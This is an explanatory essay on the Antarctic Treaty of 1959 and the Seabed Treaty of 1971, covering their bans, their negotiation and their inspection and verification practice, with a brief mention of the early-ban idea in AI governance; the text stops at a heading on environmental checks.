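# Keeping Weapons out of Antarctica and off the Seabed: The 1959 and 1971 Treaties and Their Use as Models for AI

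## Banning weapons from a place before they arrive

The Antarctic Treaty and the Seabed Treaty are Cold War agreements that keep weapons out of places where no state had yet based any. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It reserves everything south of 60° South for peaceful purposes and forbids military activity there. The Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature on 11 February 1971, is narrower. Its parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction (chemical and biological weapons, and others of comparable effect) on or under the ocean floor beyond a coastal belt 12 nautical miles wide. Both treaties are still in force. The idea of agreeing on a ban before there is anything to remove has since appeared in efforts to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and to prohibit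 superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all tasks.

### Kinds of ban

Non-armament is an agreement not to bring weapons into a place or category where there are none. For example, the parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 promised not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. The US Department of State, in *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, groups this treaty with the Antarctic Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the Latin American nuclear-free zone as agreements to keep conflict and nuclear weapons out of areas "hitherto free of them".

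Disarmament removes weapons that exist, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required. According to *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a reference list from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), each party had nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy its biological agents, toxins and delivery equipment or divert them to peaceful purposes. A treaty can combine disarmament with non-armament, since for a state that never had biological weapons, the same convention is a promise not to acquire them.

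Bans also differ in how much they cover. Demilitarization bans all military measures in an area, whatever the weapon, and Antarctica is the standard case. *The Antarctic Treaty* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1961) prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and lists bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests only as examples. An artillery battery would therefore break the rule, as would a missile silo. Soldiers may still go there, with military aircraft and ships, but only to support research or another peaceful purpose.

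Denuclearization bans nuclear weapons from an area but leaves other military uses lawful. The Seabed Treaty is an example, although the label is a little loose because the treaty also covers chemical and biological weapons. A navy may still fix a listening device or a conventional mine to the ocean floor. Officials at the time made the same distinction. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (1969), Gerard Smith, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, welcomed a Soviet draft because it dealt with "denuclearization rather than demilitarization of the seabed".

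*Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, by the historian Ryan Musto (2019), describes Antarctica as the only demilitarized continent and the world's first denuclearized zone. The Antarctic Treaty never mentions nuclear weapons by name. Article V forbids nuclear explosions, whether for engineering or weapons tests, and the disposal of radioactive waste. Article I's general ban on military measures rules out stationing warheads there.

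### The case for acting early

In March 1969 the new US president, Richard Nixon, gave instructions to the US delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Conference in Geneva. He wrote in *Letter From President Nixon to the U.S. Representative* that a seabed agreement, like the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, would "prevent an arms race before it had a chance to start".

A state gives up less by agreeing to non-armament than by disarming. Disarming takes away weapons it has paid for and built its war plans around, while non-armament removes only an option, perhaps one it had barely considered. Non-armament is also easier in domestic politics, because few people have reasons to defend a weapon that nobody has deployed. Once a weapon is in service, it has a place in the budget, and the officers who train with it and the company that makes it have reasons to fight a treaty.

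States also fear being the only one to disarm. If two states agree to destroy their missiles and one hides a tenth of its stock, the honest state ends up worse off than before, so each has reason to wait for the other. In an area with no weapons, a state that cheats has to build up from nothing, which takes time and may attract notice, and the honest parties have given up no weapons in the meantime. Checking is also simpler in one respect, because there is no declared stockpile to count and a single prohibited weapon proves a breach.

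Nixon's letter allows a rough comparison because it also covered the conference's other business. On a comprehensive nuclear test ban, disagreement over verification had so far blocked a treaty. The delegation was to keep pressing for an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. Chemical and biological weapons awaited a United Nations study. All of these concerned arsenals or programmes that already existed. Six days before the letter's release, Smith (1969), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, had told Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the seabed was the only item on the Geneva agenda that appeared negotiable. Smith was asking for authority to make a proposal and had a reason to play up its chances, but the item that looked easiest was also the one that did not require any country to stop doing anything.

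The Arctic offers some evidence for banning weapons before they arrive. Musto recounts that people have suggested extending the Antarctic rules to the Arctic ever since 1959, but nothing has come of it. Russian and American nuclear submarines have patrolled Arctic waters for decades, so a ban there would have to remove forces already in place. But timing is only one of the differences between the poles. The Arctic includes Russian and American territory, and a US editorial noted in 1959 that a ban there would make it harder for the two countries to fire intercontinental missiles at each other. An Arctic treaty might well have failed even then.

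### The doubt about easy bans

An early ban may be easy only because nobody wanted the weapon. If so, the treaty forbids something that would not have happened anyway, and the absence of violations is no achievement. Scoville (1977), a former US arms control official, made this criticism of the Outer Space Treaty, arguing that agreement came more easily because neither the American nor the Soviet government had any real desire for the weapons it was giving up. Scoville argued more broadly that arms control had rarely limited nuclear arms, and that some agreements, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, had become the basis for expanded weapons programmes.

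The Antarctic case gives some support to the doubt. Musto found that the Eisenhower administration liked that arms control on such an isolated continent seemed unlikely to help or hurt disarmament talks elsewhere. The United States was then the strongest nuclear power and did not want to accept limits in places it cared about more. *Pax Antarctica*, a later article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that military interest in the continent had diminished since the treaty. If interest was fading by itself, the treaty deserves less credit for the absence of military bases.

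But a government that does not want a weapon may still be unsure whether a rival wants it. Musto also reports that the United States pushed for the Antarctic Treaty partly out of fear that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons there. The Department of State's account records similar fears in the 1960s about missile launchers on the ocean floor. Two governments that are indifferent to a weapon can still both build it if each suspects the other will do so first. A ban with some means of checking compliance can prevent this, which would make it worth having even though neither side gave up anything it wanted.

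Scoville also conceded that the Outer Space Treaty had halted many "fanciful schemes" then coming from almost every aerospace group. Governments may not have wanted orbital weapons, but companies were already drawing up plans for them, and programmes gain defenders through such proposals. On this view, the best time to ban a weapon is after someone has thought of it but before anyone's career or factory depends on it.

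It is still unclear how much either treaty prevented. A place may have no weapons because a ban worked or because no government wanted to put them there, and telling which is true depends on what governments were planning and fearing when they signed. The answer may differ between Antarctica and the seabed, and between 1971 and today, because military planners may now want weapons that their predecessors thought pointless.

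### The two treaties compared

The Antarctic Treaty had 58 parties in December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Of these, 29 are consultative parties, which may vote on Antarctic decisions and send inspectors. They are the twelve original signatories and seventeen other states that have qualified by doing substantial research on the continent. SIPRI names 95 parties to the Seabed Treaty as of 1 January 2023, or 94 without Taiwan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Seabed Treaty* gives the figure as 169, which is wrong.

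| | Antarctic Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Signed 1 December 1959; in force 23 June 1961 | Opened for signature 11 February 1971; in force 18 May 1972 |
| **Area** | Everything south of 60° South, including ice shelves; states keep their high-seas rights there | Seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond a coastal zone of 12 nautical miles (22 km) |
| **What is banned** | All military measures, such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests; nuclear explosions; disposal of radioactive waste | Implanting or placing weapons of mass destruction; structures, launchers and other facilities specifically designed to store, test or use them |
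| **What stays lawful** | Military personnel and equipment for research or other peaceful purposes; peaceful nuclear energy | Conventional weapons and other military equipment on the seabed; nuclear-armed submarines |
| **Right of access** | Consultative parties' observers may enter any station or installation at any time | Any party may watch without interfering; entry only by agreement |
| **Decision-making body** | Yearly Consultative Meeting, deciding by consensus | None; review conferences met in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and ten parties can request a fourth |
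| **Parties** | 58 (December 2025) | 95 (January 2023), counting Taiwan |

The Seabed Treaty has more members than the Antarctic Treaty but fewer of the states that matter most to it, the nine countries with nuclear weapons. SIPRI lists the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and India as parties to the Seabed Treaty, but not France, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Its list for the Antarctic Treaty includes all nine except Israel.

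The treaties also differ in how a state can leave. A party to the Seabed Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a standard clause in arms control. The Antarctic Treaty has no such clause and provides for withdrawal only through its amendment procedure. A party that does not ratify an amendment within two years of its taking effect ceases to be a party. If an amendment approved at a review conference has still not taken effect after two years, any party may give notice and leave two years later.

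### Inspecting on site and observing from outside

Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are complying. It can deter a state from cheating, and it gives the others a reason to keep complying when rumours of violations start.

Verification in Antarctica relies on observers entering sites in person. Under Article VII, each consultative party may choose observers from among its own nationals and must give their names to the other consultative parties. Observers may enter any area of the continent at any time, including all stations, installations and equipment, without permission from the state that runs a station. They may also board ships and aircraft where these load or unload, but the article gives them no right to stop a ship under way. Consultative parties may also observe from the air. While doing this work, observers are subject only to the courts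 of their own country, so a state that claims the territory around a station cannot prosecute them. Their reports go to all the consultative parties.

Article VII also requires each party to tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it means to bring. Inspectors can therefore compare what they find with what the party declared, and an undeclared military cargo would be suspicious in itself.

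The Seabed Treaty relies on observation. Parties may use their own ships and instruments to watch one another's activities, but they may not interfere and have no right to enter. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a smaller state that suspects a violation can ask another state for help. If reasonable doubts remain, the doubting state and the state responsible for the activity first consult under Article III, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Seabed Treaty Text*. If that fails, the doubting state notifies the other parties, and those concerned cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include inspecting the object. The last resort is the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom each hold a veto. A suspected state can therefore do a good deal to delay any step beyond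 observation.

An observer outside a structure can learn where it is, how large it is and who visits it, but it is much harder to establish what a sealed container holds. This matters for the Seabed Treaty because its prohibitions depend on whether a weapon is nuclear, chemical or biological and whether a facility was "specifically designed" for such weapons. The wording of an inspection right can hide this difficulty. Smith noted in 1969 that Soviet negotiators wanted to replace the American phrase "right of observation" with "right of verification", while conceding that nobody would gain access to the facilities.

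The scope of each ban probably helps explain how states check compliance. Antarctica is fully demilitarized, so a state that complies with the treaty should have no military secrets there and loses little by admitting inspectors. On the seabed, listening devices and other military equipment remain lawful, and a right of entry would expose them. The narrower seabed ban spares inspectors from searching for every small military object on the ocean floor, and Musto notes that American negotiators defended it as easier to enforce. But under that ban, showing that a suspicious object is military does not establish a violation.

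## How the Antarctic Treaty was agreed in 1959

Before 1959 no state had put nuclear weapons, missiles or a combat garrison in Antarctica. But soldiers and warships had been going there for fifteen years, mostly to back up territorial claims, and had once opened fire. The treaty was therefore only partly a non-armament agreement, because as well as keeping out weapons that nobody had yet brought, it ended some existing military practices.

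### Soldiers and warships before the treaty

Seven states claim territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most of them have no dispute with neighbouring claimants, but claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. According to *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* (Hayton, 1960), Britain's claim includes all of Argentina's and all but the westernmost ten degrees of longitude of Chile's.

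During the Second World War, Britain sent a secret naval expedition, Operation Tabarin, to defend its Antarctic claim. A party of fourteen men set up bases at Deception Island and Port Lockroy in February 1944, and the expedition added one at Hope Bay, at the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, a year later. The stated reason was to deny harbours to German raiders, but the government worried more about Argentina, whose navy had been leaving claim markers in the same area. The men spent much of their time surveying, and after the war a civilian organisation took over their bases.

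The American effort was far larger. In the southern summer of 1946–47 the US Navy sent about 4,700 men, 13 ships and more than twenty aircraft south in Operation Highjump. According to Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, the operation was meant to train crews and test equipment in the cold, and to consolidate and extend American sovereignty. The United States has never made a formal claim, but from 1936 to 1958 it quietly collected grounds for one. The fleet went home after a single season and left no garrison. Repeating the exercise today would probably break the treaty, because training a fleet for polar operations is a military purpose even if its aircraft also make maps.

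The rivalry on the peninsula became more dangerous. In February 1948 Argentina sent a squadron of cruisers and destroyers there on manoeuvres, and Britain sent a cruiser in reply. The following January Argentina, Britain and Chile each declared that they saw no need to send warships south of 60° South that season, apart from customary movements. They renewed these declarations every year through the 1950s. The declarations were a limited form of arms control, and they used the line that the treaty later adopted as its boundary.

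On 1 February 1952, a British party was landing stores at Hope Bay to rebuild its burned-down base when Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the men's heads and forced them back to their ship. Nobody was hurt. The governor of the Falkland Islands came south in a warship with marines, the British landed again, and Argentina blamed a local commander for exceeding orders. A year later, Royal Marines pulled down an Argentine hut and a Chilean hut on Deception Island and arrested two Argentines.

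*Antarctica made a military-free continent* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) dates the shooting by Argentine forces at British troops to 1948, whereas *Fifty years on*, by the historian Peter Beck (2009), dates the Hope Bay clash to 1952. The later date is correct. The earlier one may come from confusion with the naval stand-off of 1948, or with the fire that destroyed the first Hope Bay base that November. Since the clash happened in 1952, the naval declarations were already in place when the shots were fired. They restrained warships but not armed men on shore, and they did not resolve the territorial dispute.

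All these incidents were about ownership. States sent sailors and put up huts because they thought a visible presence strengthened a claim. None of them had built a weapon or a war plan around Antarctica. An agreement that banned bases but left the claims in dispute would not have removed the motive for these incidents.

### Soviet stations and American fears

The Cold War reached Antarctica with the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union had hunted whales in Antarctic waters since 1946 but had no stations on land until it joined preparations for the programme. Twelve countries took part in the Antarctic work, and the same twelve later signed the treaty. They had an informal understanding that nothing done under the programme would count towards a territorial claim.

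By February 1958 the Soviet Union had five bases in Antarctica and was setting up a sixth, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), an estimate prepared with the intelligence branches of the armed services and the State Department. Only the United States was doing more there. All the Soviet stations were in the sector that Australia claims. When the Australian government learned of the Soviet plans, it hastily issued an "invitation", which the Soviet government ignored.

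The agencies had no evidence that the Soviet Union wanted Antarctica for military purposes, beyond any use its armed forces might make of the scientific data. They thought it unlikely that Moscow would test missiles or base submarines and aircraft there. The American press was more alarmed. Beck quotes a *New York Times* article of October 1959 that warned of an "Antarctic Albania" with launching pads that could be used to blackmail the whole Southern Hemisphere. As Beck points out, military experts could have objected that the submarines and missiles of the time had too short a range, and that Antarctic conditions made any base hard to supply.

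Inside the government, the argument for acting was about the long term. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1958) on 6 March, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for military purposes soon. He was concerned about the next twenty years or more, and compared the continent with Alaska, which few people had thought valuable when the United States bought it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that bases in Antarctica were feasible at all. Neither man wanted an American base, but they disagreed about how seriously to take a military use that no one could yet describe. Dulles's position is close to the general case for banning weapons early.

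They also differed over what to do about the Soviet Union. Paul Daniels, the State Department's special adviser on Antarctica, had asked the Chiefs in January whether Moscow would be easier to control inside an international arrangement or outside one. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) also records Burke's fear that at McMurdo, where the navy was spending heavily in a sector claimed by New Zealand, the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot". The Chiefs wanted to make a large American claim and keep the Soviet Union out of any joint administration.

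Dulles at first agreed with them, but came to think that the plan could not work because other governments would not support it and only force would remove the Soviets from their stations. Muntean quotes the administration's reasoning that the Russians were already there and that "failure to invite them would not cause them to leave". According to the intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union would probably stay away from a conference if the United States claimed territory first, but would probably attend if Washington made no claim and proposed military neutralization.

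President Dwight Eisenhower sided with Dulles, and the United States reserved its rights but claimed no territory. On 3 May 1958, Eisenhower announced that the United States had invited eleven countries, including the Soviet Union, to negotiate (*Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, 1958). All eleven accepted.

The Pentagon supported the treaty on the condition that it set no precedent for outer space. At the March meeting, the Chiefs had warned that Moscow might propose the same arrangement for other parts of the world. Later in that meeting, the president's science adviser presented options for an American space programme and named military considerations as one of its main motives. The condition suited the administration, which at first justified the Antarctic measures as an isolated endeavour, as Musto found in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019).

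### Setting the claims aside

Officials from the twelve countries held private preparatory talks in Washington for more than a year before the conference opened on 15 October 1959. By mid-May they had met 46 times, and Daniels believed that the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed only about which other countries could join the treaty and how the parties would settle disputes.

The negotiators reached agreement on membership and disputes by demanding little of states. Any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, but other states need the consent of every consultative party. At the time, this let the United States veto the entry of communist governments it did not recognise, such as the one in Beijing. Hayton reports that the United States and Britain tried to give an international court some compulsory jurisdiction over disputes, but that the Soviet Union and the Latin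 American countries refused. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every state involved agrees.

Territory was harder to agree on, because the twelve governments held incompatible positions. Seven claimed parts of the continent. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but said they might have rights of their own. The Soviet Union cited Admiral Bellingshausen, who it said had discovered Antarctica in 1820. Article IV allows each government to keep the position it held before the treaty.

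The first paragraph of Article IV protects existing positions. A state that signs does not give up a claim or a "basis of claim", a phrase that covers the American and Soviet reservations. Signing also does not affect whether a state recognises anyone else's claim. Under the second paragraph, while the treaty is in force, nothing a state does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

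The second paragraph of Article IV contributes much to arms control. Before 1959 a government could hope that keeping a hut, a flag and a few sailors in Antarctica would one day help its case in court. Under Article IV, neither building such a hut nor tearing down another state's affects a claim. The participants also had a reason to hurry. As Hayton notes, the informal understanding about political gains lapsed with the Geophysical Year, so from 1 January 1959 until the treaty came into force on 23 June 1961, anything a state did in Antarctica could again support a claim.

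But by setting their claims aside in Article IV, the claimant states accepted that they would not try to keep foreign military bases and nuclear explosions out of the territory they claimed, as a government in control of its own territory can. They could hardly have stopped a superpower anyway, as Australia had just discovered. They therefore insisted that the treaty itself ban both, which it does in Articles I and V. The issue was more urgent for Argentina, Australia, Chile and New Zealand because they were the inhabited countries closest to the continent. Dulles told the National Security Council that the Australians were "genuinely and legitimately worried" about military bases.

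The bargain suited the two superpowers as well. Their scientists could work anywhere without asking a claimant's permission, and each had some assurance that the other would not turn a research station into a military one. Beck cites John Heap, a long-serving British official, who judged that the parties gained little from the treaty but that it was worthwhile because of what they stood to lose without it.

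The treaty's duration was important because the freeze on claims lasts only as long as the treaty does. The preamble refers to peaceful use "forever" and no article sets an end date, but many people came to believe that the treaty would expire in 1991. *The Times* reported in December 1959 that it ran for thirty years, and Daniels, who had helped to negotiate it, wrote the same in the 1970s. Both had misread Article XII, which allows any consultative party to call a review conference after thirty years. In 1991 the consultative parties issued a declaration celebrating the treaty and did not hold a review.

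### What counts as a military measure

Article I begins, "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only." Among other things, it prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as establishing military bases and fortifications, carrying out military maneuvers and testing any type of weapon. Its second paragraph allows military personnel or equipment to be used for research "or for any other peaceful purpose".

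The words "such as" leave the list of examples open, so a fuel dump for warships, a radar station built to direct bombers, or a store of rifles kept for a landing on the next island would also count as a military measure. The words "inter alia" (among other things) make military measures only one kind of thing that the peaceful-purposes rule excludes. In principle, an activity could break Article I without being a military measure, although it is hard to think of a clear example.

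Whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose, so an air force crew may fly scientists to the South Pole, but a civilian contractor may not test a missile part there. This rule follows from how states worked in Antarctica in the 1950s. The US armed forces carried the American scientists and their supplies, so a ban on soldiers would have closed much of the research programme. Daniels assured the Chiefs that nobody intended to interfere with these transport operations.

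American officers had seen early on that it can be hard to establish what something is for. In talks on 24 January, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Burke asked for a careful definition of "demilitarization", since an airfield can easily be converted to military use. General Eddleman suggested calling the policy "non-militarization" and defining it to mean that states would not use the continent for *purely* military purposes. Daniels thought this was probably better.

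With the adverb, the treaty would have forbidden only purely military uses, so a state could have flown bombers from a runway as long as supply planes landed there too. The wording that the twelve governments adopted allows the runway but not the bombers. Burke's difficulty remains, because a long runway looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it, and the treaty defines neither "peaceful" nor "military".

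The negotiators also avoided any exception for weapons. The State Department's research bureau, one of the agencies behind the 1958 intelligence estimate, had warned against allowing defensive arms. It expected the Soviet Union to see such an exception as a pretext for bringing in forces, and thought it might then arm its own stations. The exception in Article I covers military personnel and equipment, and only for peaceful purposes.

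The allowance for military personnel became somewhat wider during the talks. The American draft had mentioned them in connection with peaceful scientific purposes. At lunch in the Soviet embassy on 11 May 1959, Daniels told the ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, that Washington was thinking of dropping the limit to science, partly because soldiers might be useful as inspectors. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) records that Menshikov said this seemed "new" but gave no sign of disagreeing. The phrase in the final treaty, "any other peaceful purpose", reflects the broader American idea.

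### The dispute over nuclear explosions

Nuclear explosions became one of the hardest questions at the conference, although Daniels had not included them in his list of disagreements in May. Article I already banned weapons tests, but it did not explicitly cover explosions for engineering, an idea that many people took seriously in the 1950s. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission had started Project Plowshare to study whether nuclear charges could dig harbours and canals, and the United States wanted to keep such uses lawful in Antarctica.

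Argentina wanted to ban all nuclear explosions on the continent. By early November, the head of the US delegation reported, Argentina had joined Australia in offering a compromise (Phleger, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*). Under the compromise, states could carry out non-military detonations and dispose of nuclear waste only "after prior notice to and consultation among" the parties. This was a weak condition, because a state could have gone ahead once it had informed the others and listened to their objections.

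The Soviet delegation proposed ending the sentence at the word "Antarctica", which would have made it a complete ban. It argued that the rest would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. This argument had a good technical basis. A charge used to dig a harbour works in the same way as a bomb, and the people who set it off learn much of what they would learn from a weapons test. An inspector who found the crater could not tell whether it came from digging or from a weapons test. This also helps explain why the Soviet delegation would have accepted a treaty with no article on the subject. Leaving the article out would at least have kept Article I as it stood, whereas the compromise implied that some explosions could be allowed.

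Chile also favoured a ban on all nuclear testing, though it would have allowed atomic energy with every party's approval. New Zealand's first choice was a complete ban, followed by allowing explosions by unanimous consent, then the Australian–Argentine text, and finally leaving the matter to later consultation. Argentina repeated that it preferred a total ban and would accept the compromise only if general agreement proved impossible. By Phleger's account, three Southern Hemisphere claimants thus sided with the Soviet Union, which was awkward for the United States because it had called the conference.

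The United States may have had reasons beyond engineering for its objection. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, argues that it first opposed the test ban because it hoped to reserve a right to conduct nuclear tests, and that American policy in Antarctica was less enlightened than its reputation. Moore credits the anti-nuclear movement of the time with helping to get the ban into the treaty. Public fear of fallout was strong in 1959 and could plausibly have led southern governments to hold out. The record of the November debate shows only what those governments asked for, not how much of their resolve came from protest and how much from their closeness to Antarctica.

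Article V bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica, which gave the southern states most of what they wanted. The United States got a way to reopen the question. If all the consultative parties join an international agreement on nuclear energy that covers explosions and waste, the rules of that agreement will apply in Antarctica. The test-ban talks then under way in Geneva could therefore have changed the rules for the continent, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not meet the condition because France never joined. Article V also does not ban nuclear reactors, and the US Navy began running one at McMurdo in 1962.

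### Why Moscow accepted inspection

In March 1958 Eisenhower told the National Security Council to expect "a very tough inspection problem". This was reasonable, since in 1955 the Soviet Union had rejected as a scheme for espionage his "Open Skies" plan, under which each superpower would have photographed the other's territory from the air. At Geneva, Soviet negotiators were also resisting American demands for visits to Soviet soil to investigate suspected nuclear tests. Yet in April 1959 the two sides found that they could both accept an Antarctic text with no limit on the number of observers. When Menshikov and Daniels went through the draft over lunch in May, the ambassador foresaw no major difficulty with inspection. The finished treaty even permits observation from the air over the whole continent.

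Moscow most likely accepted inspection in Antarctica because it had little to lose there. If the intelligence estimate was right, its stations had no military role to hide. Foreign observers would not enter the Soviet Union itself, where secrecy protected real military advantages. In return, Soviet observers could enter every American base in Antarctica.

The treaty also gave the Soviet Union things it wanted for their own sake. The estimate named unhampered access and equal status as the main Soviet concerns. All the Soviet stations were on land claimed by Australia, and the treaty made their presence uncontroversial. Article VII gave Soviet observers the same powers as American ones. Relations between the two countries were also improving. Nikita Khrushchev visited the United States in September 1959, a month before the conference opened, and the Soviet delegate spoke afterwards of "favourable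 conditions". Beck thinks it fortunate that the twelve governments finished when they did, about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed.

The United States cared most that each country could inspect alone. If the parties instead ran an international inspectorate together, the CIA had predicted, the Soviet Union would probably insist on unanimous decisions, which would have let a state under suspicion block a visit. American officials were unwilling to accept this. Burke had told the State Department that the United States kept its agreements while the Soviets did not, and the acting secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, had urged the Council not to seek any agreement with Moscow that could not be enforced.

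The treaty meets the concern by letting a single government send its observers without putting the visit to a vote. The parties adopt common measures only by unanimity, including measures to make inspection easier, but Article IX lets them exercise their rights under the treaty whether or not they have agreed on any such measures.

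## Inspections in Antarctica from 1963 to 2026

The Antarctic Treaty lets the consultative parties inspect one another's stations but does not require them to. Inspectors need ships or aircraft, good weather and a lot of time, so how well the stations are checked depends on which governments are willing to pay for inspections.

### How an inspection works

Only the 29 consultative parties may send inspectors, but the stations of every party are open to them. In 2020, for example, Australian observers visited Mountain Evening, a Belarusian station. Belarus could not have sent inspectors to an Australian station, because it is not a consultative party. It asked for that status at the Consultative Meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, but the parties did not reach a consensus to grant it, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

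William Muntean, a former American diplomat, led an inspection in February 2020 and describes it in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In December 2019 the United States gave the other consultative parties the names and agencies of its observers. It did not have to tell them where the team was going or why. The inspectors prepared by studying public information about the sites. About 36 hours before they reached the first station, the United States told all three stations on their route to expect them.

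The treaty does not require this warning, which is a courtesy. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) explains that most stations receive one because of the risks to the inspectors. Governments still call such inspections "unannounced". A day and a half is enough time to hide rifles or lock away papers, but not to dismantle a runway or a large antenna. The warning therefore makes small items harder to find but has little effect on the search for a military base.

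At the station, many teams use a checklist agreed by the consultative parties. The list is voluntary and does not limit what inspectors may look at. Some governments fill it in for their own stations beforehand, which leaves inspectors more time to look around. Norway has warned against relying on these prefilled lists, arguing that inspectors find the most interesting information on the spot. It made this comment in a consultation of nine governments and an environmental coalition, which the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States summarised in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017).

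After an inspection, the government that carried it out reports to the Consultative Meeting. Australia let the governments concerned comment on its 2020 report before submitting it. The recommendations in these reports are not binding. Argentina said in the 2017 consultation that they reflect only the opinion of one party.

Governments have rarely used their right to observe from the air. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*, Australian observers flew over Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2010 and its Leningradskaya station in 2011. Leningradskaya had closed as a year-round base in 1991. From the air, inspectors can check an empty station for new buildings or signs of activity without making a difficult landing, but they cannot see inside. In 2020, Australia carried out the first ground inspection of Molodezhnaya since 1983.

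### The first inspections, 1963 and 1964

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964, inspecting several countries' facilities, including two Soviet stations. Because the United States had already let foreign inspectors into its own stations, its visits to the Soviet ones looked less like an accusation.

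American officials worried that surprise visits might damage the cooperation that the treaty was meant to protect. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the 1964 team to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been "friendly and cooperative" with the United States there. The United States and other governments also published their inspectors' findings, and they still do. Inspectors have remained courteous too, which makes it easier for stations to admit them, but a team ordered to preserve good relations may hesitate to record its doubts.

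Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that inspections in Antarctica would give the United States practical experience of international inspection, which he hoped would help with later agreements on nuclear testing and disarmament. Press and McGee argue that the Antarctic precedent prepared the way for inspections under later treaties, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. But that treaty came 28 years after the Antarctic one, and after a change of leadership in Moscow. The inspections in Antarctica had shown that inspection could be friendly, but they did not make the Soviet government any quicker to accept it at home.

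### Who has inspected, and where

Governments had carried out 60 inspections by February 2020, only 13 of them before 1985, according to figures from the treaty's secretariat that CSIS reports. The United States carried out eight of the first 13 but took part in only nine of the next 47. The number of countries sending inspectors rose from 12 in the treaty's first three decades to 22 in the next three.

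The United States has carried out the most inspections, but Britain has covered the most sites, with 138 in eight inspections. It did most of this work jointly with other countries. Australia carried out only one inspection in the treaty's first twenty years but six in the first two decades of this century, more than any other country in that period.

Claimant states tend to inspect the territory they claim. Argentina and Chile have carried out all six of their inspections there, and Britain six of its eight. Claimants are familiar with these areas, can reach them most cheaply, and want to know what foreigners are doing there. Australia, the main exception, has sent inspectors to the Antarctic Peninsula and the Ross Sea region, both outside its claim.

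The Soviet Union made little use of its right to inspect. CSIS suggests that its general opposition to inspections held it back. This is plausible, since frequent Soviet inspections in Antarctica would have weakened the case against foreign inspectors in Russia. Russia and the United States carried out a joint inspection in January 2012, the first by either country according to the U.S. State Department (2012), and another that December. China, a consultative party since 1985, has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015.

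Each government chooses which stations to inspect, so some have been inspected repeatedly and others never. In 2020 there were 76 stations in Antarctica, 40 of them open all year. France's Dumont d'Urville was not inspected between 1995 and December 2023, when an Australian team arrived. A list in the 2017 consultation included dozens of stations and camps that nobody had inspected for at least two decades, if ever. Many were huts or summer camps of little military interest, and some were no longer in use. But the list also included Kunlun, a Chinese station high on the inland ice, and Progress, a year-round Russian station that opened in 1989. Remoteness makes a station harder to inspect, but also harder to supply as a military base.

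### Why the totals differ

Published totals of inspections vary widely because some count expeditions and others count visits to individual sites. *The utility of inspections* (2016), a paper from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, gives a total of 386 since 1962. That figure must refer to site visits, while the secretariat's total of 60 refers to expeditions. In the 2019–20 season, for example, the United States carried out one inspection covering five sites, and Australia carried out one covering six. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts eleven inspections for that season.

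Sources disagree by a smaller margin about the number of American inspections. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (2024) gives 15, whereas CSIS gives 17 by 2020. The lower figure appears to cover only the inspections of foreign research stations in the State Department's own series. A State Department report on the 2006 inspection dates the previous one to 2001, but the 2017 consultation lists another in 2005. That inspection was of a protected area, which would explain why the department left it out. The second missing inspection is probably a smaller visit after 2013. CSIS counts two American inspections between 2013 and 2020, one of them without national security officials, while DVIDS, the US military's media service, called the 2020 inspection the first since 2012.

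### The turn to environmental checks

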